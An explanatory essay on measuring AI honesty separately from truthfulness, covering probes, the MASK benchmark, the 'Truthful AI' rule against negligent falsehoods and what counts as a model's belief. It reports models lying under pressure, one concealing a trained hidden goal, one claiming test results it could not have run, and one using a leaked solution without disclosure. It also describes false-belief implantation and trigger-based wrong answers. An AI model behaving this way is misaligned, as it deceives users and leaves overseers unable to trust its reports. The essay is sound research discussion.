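# False statements and misreported beliefs as two targets for making AI models honest

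## How an answer can be false, and how it can be dishonest

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer questions, and some of the answers are wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two possible reasons, accidental error and deliberate dishonesty. It reports that the most advanced models now invent facts less often, but that researchers have documented cases in which a model deceives strategically. Telling error from dishonesty requires comparing the answer with both the world and what the model itself represents as true.

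### From a question to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token of a question into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. Every layer rewrites the list at each position, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

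Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2 (invented figures). If the software picks an answer at random according to these probabilities, it will answer "Sydney" one time in five. A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats a language model as a probability distribution over text. Pretraining fits that distribution to a large body of documents, and post-training then adjusts it, often to reduce false answers.

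Hidden states can carry information that never reaches the answer. A probe is a small classifier used to detect that information. It takes hidden states as input and gives a score for some property, such as whether the sentence just processed is false. The best-studied kind is the linear probe, which *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes as a logistic regression at a single layer and token. Its score is σ(w·h + c), where h is the hidden state, w and c are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

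Researchers often grade probes and other detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest statements at 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so someone still has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm and accept the false alarms that result.

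### Fact, belief and statement

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. It uses T for the fact, B for what the model believes and S for what it states. Belief is hard to define for a program, but for now it can mean the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another. The benchmark measures belief in roughly this way, by asking the same neutral question three times and adding two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no.

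- **Truthfulness:** the statement matches the world (S = T).
- **Accuracy of belief:** the belief matches the world (B = T).
- **Honesty:** the statement matches the belief (S = B).

*Truthful AI* (2021) had already drawn the same triangle in the form of logical rules. For every claim p:

- truthful: states(p) ⟹ true(p)
- undeluded: believes(p) ⟹ true(p)
- honest: states(p) ⟹ believes(p)

An honest and undeluded system is therefore also truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. A truthful system is not necessarily honest and undeluded, because it can state only truths without believing them. A system that has no beliefs and never states anything satisfies all three rules, so a useful test must also check that the system answers.

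Writers do not use "truthful" and "honest" consistently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's description of how its models should behave, uses "truthful" for sincerely asserting only what the model believes, which the list above calls honesty. Ren and colleagues describe their accuracy score, which compares B with T, as a measure of truthfulness. They also complain that developers mistake tests of factual knowledge for tests of honesty, so a model looks more honest simply because it knows more.

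"Lie" is defined even less consistently. *Truthful AI* defines it as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for truth. This definition leaves out belief because it was unclear whether the systems of the time had any. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. "Misreport" is a more neutral term for any statement that differs from the model's belief, whether or not it is false or deceptive. It includes role-play, which most accounts of honesty excuse. Anthropic, for example, exempts "performative" assertions, which both sides know do not express the speaker's own view, such as a persuasive essay written on request.

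### Four cases

In *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the example of an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that must run a set of software tests and report whether they all passed. Suppose one test failed, so the true answer to "Did all the tests pass?" is no.

| Belief (B) | Statement (S) | Case | True? (S = T) | Honest? (S = B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
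| No | No | Honest truth | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Lie | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Honest mistake | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | True statement the model believes false | Yes | No |

Judging an answer by truthfulness or by honesty gives the same result for the honest truth and the lie, but opposite results for the other two cases. An agent that lost the failed result from its memory and reports a clean run has made a factual error but has been honest. So has a model that cites a non-existent article it judges to be real, a case Xiao and colleagues expressly exclude from their definition of an honesty bug. The last row, a true statement made dishonestly, needs only a mistaken agent with a reason to misport, such as one that wrongly believes the run was clean and reports a failure to get more time. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a "knowing falsehood" by the model's belief alone, and note that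 such a statement can be objectively true.

The lie and the honest mistake use the same words about the same event. Xiao and colleagues would mark the report as incorrect and its honesty as inconclusive, because the log and the report give no evidence of the agent's judgment. Hidden states may supply that evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was true. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe still separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

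An honest mistake can come from missing information or from a bad model of the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and passes on a call that happens to be wrong; nobody in that position could have done better. Another wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their correct report and disallows a valid goal. Both referees are honest but not truthful. As the paper points out, a speaker with limited knowledge can always be honest but cannot always be truthful.

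Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the two cases where the definitions disagree. They picked very hard exam questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, and took that answer to be its belief. They then trained the model to say, when asked, whether an answer it had just given was true. In one version of the training data these replies followed the facts, so every reply was a true statement the model believed false. In the other they followed the model's belief, so every reply was an honest mistake. After training, the researchers gave the model a secret objective, told it to conceal the objective, and questioned it. Training on questions where truth and belief agree makes the model confess. That effect mostly disappeared with replies that followed the facts, and came back substantially,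 though not fully, with replies that followed belief. Training on false but honest replies therefore did more for honesty elsewhere than training on true but dishonest ones, though the experiment used a single model and repeated wrong answers are an indirect sign of belief.

### Answers with no belief behind them

The table assumes that B exists. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were false, since his birthday is in autumn. Yet the model had no stable belief about the date for S to match or contradict. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in an exam. They blame the marking, because guessing is the better policy if a correct answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

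Whether a bluff counts as honest depends on the definition. Ren and colleagues put inconsistent answers in a separate "no belief" class and do not count them as lies. Friedl and colleagues use a definition in which an honest answer is the one the speaker thinks most probable, however weakly, so a model that found all dates equally likely could name any of them honestly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) borrows a third category from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true. This category fits bluffs only loosely, since Frankfurt's speaker may well have a belief and disregard it. A bluff does misstate the model's confidence, which comes in degrees that a yes-or-no B cannot record.

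Readers get little warning that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was a poor way to tell the two apart, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

### What "hallucination" covers

Bluffs are the usual example of hallucination, a word whose meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In work on summaries it came to mean anything the source document did not support, even if true. Later it was also used for fluent text that is factually wrong. The older and newer senses can conflict. If a model is given a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives, it might reply that Holmes is fictional and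 has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering might not.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses "hallucination" for cases where a model confidently gives an answer that is not true. This definition depends on what the model says (S), the truth (T) and how confident the model sounds, but not on what it believes (B), so it covers honest mistakes, bluffs and, strictly speaking, confident lies. The condition about confidence is far from standard. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also proposes splitting the category by whether rephrasing the question recovers the right answer, because a model that answers correctly under another wording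 has the fact somewhere.

A "hallucination rate" can therefore measure something other than how much a model knows. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1, a flagship system from one of the largest AI companies, has the highest accuracy on the same test, 67%. The small model's rate is low because it declines nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong.

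### How the two errors combine

For questions on which the model does have a belief, simple arithmetic shows what fixing each error would achieve. Let b be the share of yes/no questions on which the belief is false, and m the share on which the model misreports, and assume that misreports are equally common whether the belief is right or wrong. A false statement then arises either from a false belief faithfully reported or from a true belief misreported:

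false output = b(1 − m) + m(1 − b)

| b | m | False output | With no misreports | With perfect belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Suppose 10% of a model's beliefs are false (b = 0.1) and it misreports its beliefs 20% of the time (m = 0.2), whether they are true or false. Then 8% of its answers are honest mistakes and 18% are false because it lied. Ending the misreports lowers the false share from 26% to 10%. Honest mistakes rise slightly, because the 2% of answers that were true by accident now come out false. Correcting every belief instead leaves 20% of answers false, all of them lies. With b = 0.6 and the same m, full honesty raises the false share from 56% to 60%. The formula for the false share can also be written b + m(1 − 2b), which shows that full honesty increases falsehoods when more than half of the model's beliefs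 are wrong, because a misreport is then more likely to be true than false.

That reversal depends on there being only two possible answers. If a model wrongly believes that someone's birthday is 3 July and gives another date instead, that date will almost certainly be wrong too. If misreporting a false belief never produces a true answer, the share of false answers is b + m(1 − b), which is 0.68 for b = 0.6 and m = 0.2. Honesty lowers that share to 0.60.

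Real misreports are not spread evenly either. On prompts that people wrote to tempt models into lying, Ren and colleagues measured lying rates from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, both released by February 2025. These rates apply to models under pressure, not in everyday use. Across 27 models, belief accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score tended to fall (−0.60). In the formula's terms, scale reduced b but not m. If b fell to 0.01 with m still at 0.2, about 21% of yes/no answers would be false, and nearly all the false answers would be lies.

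## Arguments for judging a model by truth and for judging it by belief

Anyone who sets a rule for what AI models may say has to decide whether it forbids false statements or dishonest ones. *Truthful AI* argues for a rule against falsehoods. Ren and colleagues argue that honesty needs its own test, and built the MASK benchmark for this purpose.

### The case for truth

The rule in *Truthful AI* forbids only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The rule refers to likelihood because the people who enforce it will not always know what is false, and to feasibility because a system cannot always know either. To decide whether a falsehood was negligent, evaluators consider the information the system had, how well AI systems of the time understand the topic, and how strict the field's standards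 are, but not why the system made the statement.

In the paper's example, an AI system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the part called UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other AI systems in the same business would have answered more accurately or admitted that they did not know, so it can be judged without finding out what the system believed.

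Judging a model by truth is appealing largely because evaluators can do it without knowing what the model believes. To test its honesty, they need an account of what it believes and a way to measure those beliefs. A developer who wanted a system free to lie could therefore make it very hard to interpret. Training might have the same effect without anyone intending it, if systems that can lie undetected earn higher rewards. It can also be unclear whose belief matters. A company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that other staff know to be false. We might then say that the company lied, although the spokesperson did not. A network of AI systems could mislead people in the same way, without any one part contradicting its own beliefs. Under a rule about truth, the company that built the network could still be responsible.

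Tools for reading models' beliefs have improved since 2021. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a session in which an early version rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that its new strategy "wins decisively" in test runs, though it could not run code. A tool that translates hidden states into English described the passage as an invented experiment, which suggests that the model was lying rather than mistaken. But the tool's descriptions can be wrong, and they weren't needed to show that the report was false, because the model had no way to run the tests.

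A critic can object that judging by truth replaces one difficulty with another, since evaluators must now know the facts. Informed people disagree, for instance, about how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. *Truthful AI* would have evaluators penalise overconfidence on such questions instead of picking a side. An unqualified statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment would be negligent, but a hedged statement that mentioned the disagreement would be acceptable. A system could even suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Systems might therefore add too many caveats. *Truthful AI* predicts that developers will avoid this because it would irritate users, but concedes that hedging may not protect some users from a skilled deceiver.

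The problem gets harder when a system knows more than its evaluators. They must then either penalise claims they cannot check, which deprives users of the system's knowledge, or accept them, which lets the system lie freely. This was not urgent in 2021, when groups of human experts still outperformed AI on almost all questions. It has since become urgent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models solved two open problems in black hole physics before their release in November. *Truthful AI* suggests having trusted AI systems judge the others, or certifying training methods instead of individual statements. Neither was a finished method, and a model trained on its evaluators' verdicts may learn what they approve of instead of what is true.

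Evaluators may also be corrupt. A body with the power to declare statements false would be useful for censorship and propaganda. To guard against this, *Truthful AI* proposes that evaluators publish their reasoning, treat many rulings as provisional and concentrate on egregious untruths, and that the rules not apply to human speech. These precautions reduce the danger but do not remove it. A test of honesty largely avoids it, because comparing a statement with a belief requires no official view of the facts.

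Another premise is that falsehoods do harm whatever the speaker believed. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a model's advice is no safer because the model believed what it said. Yet the paper says that falsehoods from GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, typically did little damage, because most people knew not to trust it and its errors were rarely both believable and important. It argues that most of the danger will probably come from statements chosen to serve some purpose without regard for truth. It therefore seems odd for a rule to ignore how a falsehood came about. The paper replies that a ban on every falsehood a system could have recognised also covers the dangerous ones, so nobody has to work out which those are.

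Penalties can still depend on how severe a falsehood is. The paper suggests giving each claim an accuracy score from 0 to 1 and measuring its falsity as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger a puts more weight on severe falsehoods. For example, with a = 1, a system that makes five slightly inaccurate claims, each scored 0.8, has a total falsity of 1, and so does a system that makes four perfectly accurate claims and one outright false claim, scored 0. With a = 3, the totals are 0.04 and 1, so the outright false claim counts 25 times as much as the five slightly inaccurate ones together.

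A rule that required only honesty would also leave a loophole, which *Truthful AI* calls "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for making a false statement and for saying only what it believes, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer could even train the false belief into the system on purpose. A system with false beliefs will act on them and make mistakes, but *Truthful AI* argues that a developer could limit this problem by using the system only where its false beliefs mislead users and do little harm to its own performance, or by changing its beliefs temporarily. This argument is based on incentives, and the paper reports no actual case.

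Judging by truth closes the loophole only if ignorance is no excuse either. The paper therefore judges a statement by what other systems could have recognised, not by what the system that made it knew. Otherwise companies would gain by deploying systems that seem weak. But the comparison fails if no similar systems exist, or if all of them have an incentive to tell the same falsehood. In those cases, evaluators could train benchmark systems to predict accuracy scores, and call a statement negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark gave it an unacceptably low score. A sincere error that the benchmark shares would still go unpunished, so the rule removes the excuse of sincere error only for mistakes that a good system of the time would have avoided.

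Judging whole systems brings further problems. If one answer in 1,000 is a negligent falsehood, evaluators need thousands of test questions to measure the rate. If they score a system by the share of its claims that are false, a developer can improve the score by making the system state many obvious truths. And if the test questions differ from what real users ask, a system could be truthful during certification and lie afterwards. Since no system is likely to avoid every falsehood, *Truthful AI* suggests a weaker worst-case guarantee that a system never lies to cover up an earlier mistake.

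The paper suggests that certifying some systems as honest could be one part of a standard, and objects only to relying on honesty alone. It also claims that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. This is plausible, because a system can hardly keep stating truths unless it keeps track of them, but the guarantee doesn't cover real systems, which make mistakes.

### The case for belief

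Ren and colleagues object that scoring models on truth rewards knowledge. An early example is TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of how readily models repeat plausible falsehoods. Larger models did worse on it at first because they repeated human misconceptions more often, but even larger models later did better. Neither trend shows a change in how willing models were to contradict their own beliefs. Ren and colleagues point out that Anthropic nonetheless described its honesty evaluations in 2023 as tests of whether models give "accurate and factual information". They call presenting greater capability as greater safety "safetywashing".

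Defenders of judging models by truth can reasonably reply that this complaint applies to accuracy scores, not to the rule in *Truthful AI*. That rule lets a system decline almost any question, so an ignorant system can satisfy it by staying silent. A knowledgeable system can still do badly. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in factual recall on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, but 15th at avoiding wrong answers, which are the only answers that could break a rule against falsehoods.

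Ren and colleagues also distinguish what a model can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity). A more knowledgeable model can still state falsehoods when it has a reason to. One of their experiments supports the distinction, because an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8% without giving them any facts about the questions.

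To measure this propensity separately from knowledge, MASK starts from a proposition with a value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps.

1. A prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to misstate the value, and the model's reply supplies the statement, S. The setting might be a grant proposal or a press statement that could mislead real readers.
2. Neutral questions about the same proposition establish the belief, B, if the model has a consistent one.
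3. A second language model acts as judge and extracts a value from each reply. A program then compares S with B to score honesty, and B with the true value (11.4% in this example) to score accuracy.

Ren and colleagues use the judge only to extract values because they found that asking a judge directly whether two replies agreed was unreliable. A vague reply such as "some people say" counts as evasive, not as a lie.

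Some prompts pressure the model by asking it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, invent statistics, write disinformation or stand by an earlier false answer. Others set up a situation where a well-known fact is inconvenient. Another group gives the model facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else. This group makes up 27% of the private examples behind Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *MASK*. It has no neutral questions, because the test takes the supplied facts as the model's belief.

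The lying rates from early 2025 are out of date, but the full results from that time still show a weakness in the honesty score. The score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so evasive replies and missing beliefs raise it.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Honest ÷ (honest + lied) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% | 23.0% |
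| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7% | 44.9% | 30.4% | 55.1% | 35% | 75.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% | 82.2% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% | 72.5% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, is the most honest of the four by the official score. But it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of examples, and it scored well mostly because it evaded questions or had no belief about the answer. A fairer measure is the number of honest answers divided by the total number of honest answers and lies. This puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, though the larger Llama model still does worse than the small one.

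The same weakness affects the finding that honesty falls as training compute rises (a rank correlation of −0.60). When Ren and colleagues removed the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. They also tried a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying on a prompt if it lies in any of ten attempts. With the same examples removed, this measure did not correlate with compute. There is therefore better evidence that scale does not make models honest than that it makes them dishonest.

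The repeated attempts also show that lies are concentrated on certain prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of prompts in a single attempt, and on 42.1% at least once in ten attempts. If every prompt had a 26.6% chance of producing a lie on each attempt, the model would have lied at least once on about 95% of them (1 − 0.734^10). But on more than half of the prompts it did not lie in any of the ten attempts, so it must have lied often on some of the others.

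Much of what MASK reveals comes from the pressure it puts on models, not from comparing their statements with their beliefs. When a model's belief is right, any statement that contradicts it is false. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's belief was right in 82.2% of examples, so a test that applied the same pressure and compared replies with the facts would probably have caught most of the same lies. Comparing replies with beliefs changes the verdict only when the model's belief is wrong, though it could also be useful for questions no evaluator knows the answer to.

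The comparison has its own sources of error. Neutral answers may not reveal what a model believes, though Ren and colleagues have some evidence that they do. They asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in earlier replies, using questions meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking it out of its assigned role. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. The judge also makes mistakes. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic process agreed with them 86.4% of the time. Small gaps between models may therefore be due to the judge's errors.

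Intent is harder to deal with. Ren and colleagues include it in their definition of a lie, but the benchmark does not check whether the model intends to deceive. It relies on scenarios in which a false reply could plausibly deceive someone, and leaves out fiction and obvious role-play. Even so, Scale Labs estimates that 15–25% of the prompts in most categories, and around half of the disinformation prompts, explicitly ask the model to contradict its beliefs. A model that complies has followed an instruction, and whether it has also lied to anyone depends on who will read the result and what they know about it.

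Neither MASK nor the rule against negligent falsehoods counts omissions, so a model can leave out the one fact that would change a reader's mind and still pass. *Truthful AI* proposes follow-up questions as a remedy, which it calls "truthfulness amplification", but they help only users who think to ask them. A user might ask, for example, whether a day of independent research would change their mind. The system must then admit that something is missing, raise suspicion by refusing to answer, or state a falsehood that evaluators could check.

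### What developers promise and what they test

Developers' written rules tend to define honesty in terms of belief. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should assert only what it believes. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for ChatGPT, said models should not mislead users by intentionally making untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change users' understanding. The Model Spec therefore covers omission, which MASK leaves out.

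xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as "knowingly making false statements" that the model intends people to accept as true, and uses MASK to measure it. The definition and the test do not quite match. A true statement that the model believes false is not deception by xAI's definition, but MASK counts it as a lie. xAI had also set a 50% limit on dishonesty in its safety framework. The following week, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this was no serious concern, because it did not expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

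Some newer models score far better, but developers do not all use the same version of the test.

| Model | Version of MASK | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | Private examples | 95.3% |
| o1 | Private examples | 59.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Private examples | 42.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Public examples | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public examples | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Public examples | 89.1% |
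| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 98.1% |

The scores on private examples come from Scale Labs and date from September 2025 or earlier, since they already appear in Scale AI's *MASK*, an older copy of the leaderboard. On the same leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% in its standard mode and 82.1% in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, so a model's honesty score can differ by about ten points with no change in what it has learned. The scores on public examples come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an April 2026 Anthropic system card.

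The Grok scores are 100% minus the dishonesty rates in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which are 0.67% and 1.90%. xAI changed the grading for this version so that a reply does not count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. The published figures do not show how much of the improvement over earlier Grok models comes from greater honesty and how much from the new grading.

Anthropic tested both truth and honesty in its September 2026 card, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did well on truth but poorly on honesty. The AA-Omniscience score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Claude Mythos 5 and ahead of all other Claude models. On MASK, it was less honest than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts, the instructions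 a model receives before a conversation begins. When these steered it towards false claims, the model wrote that the moon landing was a hoax or that aliens built the pyramids. It recognised in its written reasoning that the claims were false, but went along with them, partly because it judged them "low-harm".

Such replies may break Anthropic's own rule, depending on the audience. The constitution exempts performative statements only if both sides recognise them as performative, and a user who cannot see the system prompt may not. Under xAI's revised grading, some of these replies might not count as lies. A rule against negligent falsehoods would be simpler to apply here, because almost any current AI system could recognise the moon-landing claim as false.

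Tests of truth and tests of belief can both miss some failures. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Such an answer may be true and may be the model's best guess, with only the confidence wrong. Anthropic also gave its models coding tasks whose solution was already in the files, and checked whether they told the user where the answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without disclosing it 70.1% of the time, but every sentence in its final message could still have been true and sincere.

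## What counts as a belief of a language model

Comparing a model's statement with its belief requires a rule for deciding what the model believes. MASK treats the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief, but other rules are possible.

| Evidence | A model believes a claim if... |
|---|---|
| Neutral questioning | it states the claim with high probability once the smallest possible change to the prompt has removed any pressure to deny it |
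| Context | the text before its reply contains clear evidence for the claim, such as the output of a software tool |
| Training | it predicts a body of training text well, and could not do so without treating the claim as true |
| Hidden states | its hidden states mark the claim as true, and it uses that mark in deciding what to write |
| Behaviour | a single number, its degree of belief in the claim, predicts its answers and decisions across many prompts |

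Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute a belief to a model if it passes any one of three tests, based on questioning, context and training. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in the model's hidden states. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer them from its behaviour. By all five tests, a capable model would probably count as believing that Paris is the capital of France. The tests can give different results for a model that is playing a role, repeating a phrase it was trained on, or still reasoning.

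### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some researchers think the concept of belief does not apply to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's claim that a bare-bones model "doesn't 'really' know anything", because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system works. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for seeing the truth, yet people track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text. This argument shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the network may contain no suitable state, in which case they think talk of belief would not be very useful.

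Other sceptics object that a model's words don't refer to anything or express any intention. Herrmann and Levinstein set this objection aside because they care about whether a state inside the model tracks the truth and guides the model's behaviour.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a short argument that language models have beliefs. Models can name the capital of France, so they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A sceptic can deny that naming the capital shows knowledge, since an encyclopedia also contains the answer without knowing it. The paper also gives a more demanding account, on which a belief is defective if it is false. Imagining something false is not a defect, so a model that merely imagines a claim does not believe it, even if it represents the claim internally.

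*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) instead follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. People already do this when they say that a coding assistant "thinks" they use one package manager when they use another, and fix the problem by correcting it. Philosophers who think that belief requires a particular internal structure would find this insufficient, but a test of honesty can leave that dispute open as long as B is stable enough to compare with S.

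### Questions, context and training

Neutral questioning works only if removing the pressure leaves the belief unchanged. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, a rival model. Without that prompt it would call itself Gemini, so "I am Qwen" looks like a misreport. But they found it very hard to talk the model out of its new identity, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which suggests it was not simply following instructions. Models given MASK prompts, by contrast, almost always returned to their real identity when told to stop role-playing. A sentence in a prompt can therefore pressure a model to make a false statement or give it evidence that the statement is true, and a tester who removes the sentence may not know which it did.

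Using the context as evidence of a model's beliefs assumes that the model accepts what it reads. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. This would count as dishonest under MASK because it contradicts the prompt, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. Most of the Google models they tested rated MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Being asked about the prompts may have made the models suspicious, so it's unclear what they believed was real while replying. The log of a failed software test is better evidence of belief, since an agent has little reason to read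 it as fiction.

A model that acts on a claim in its prompt may only be going along with it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a labelled section of the prompt given to Qwen3-8B, a small model. When the model used a fact, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count a reply as showing belief only if it uses the fact without mentioning the source, and by that measure the model believed 9% of the facts on simple questions. They then trained it on documents that treated such facts as true, placing a labelled section with the relevant fact before each document. On facts it had not seen in training, the rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, however, it gave up these facts more readily than models trained on one false fact each. Rewarding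 it for not mentioning the source raised the rate further, but the researchers note that this also made the rate a less reliable sign of belief.

Training a model to give an answer is weak evidence that it believes that answer if a reflex would earn the same reward. Smith and colleagues consider a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. Its replies to Alice could have any of three explanations. The model may still believe the right answer but withhold it, it may have learned that the name changes which answer is right, or the name may trigger the wrong answer without involving any belief.

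One way to tell whether a model believes a claim or only recites it is to check whether it uses the claim in related tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of invented documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the models related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In most cases the models used the false claim in these tasks and defended it when another model argued against it.

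Models held claims that contradict basic science less consistently. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Neutral questions could therefore suggest either that the model believed the law or that it didn't, depending on what they asked it to do.

### Beliefs inside the network

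Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. Under a suitable payment rule, a person who thinks rain is 70% likely expects to earn the most by saying 70%. Language models can't receive the money and may not care about it, but researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

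| Condition | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about settled questions on which the model should have true beliefs | A state that does not track truth, and so cannot explain the model's success |
| Coherence | The state treats a claim and its negation as opposites, and gives rephrasings the same value | A state that tracks wording |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works across subjects | A state that tracks truth only in one area, such as comparisons of numbers |
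| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Information that a probe can read but the model ignores |

No single condition is enough. Earlier researchers selected probes for accuracy on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. More varied sentences would help, but a probe trained on settled facts might still learn to detect claims that are "true and easy to check online".

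Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs are coherent without knowing which ones are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model should not believe both that it does and that it doesn't. Coherence alone can't identify a model's beliefs, though, because too many other properties of statements are also coherent, including "most Westerners believe this".

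If a model represented truth the same way across all statements, researchers could read its beliefs on questions where they know neither the answer nor what the model thinks. One study found some evidence against this: truth seemed to have different directions in hidden states for positive and negated statements about cities.

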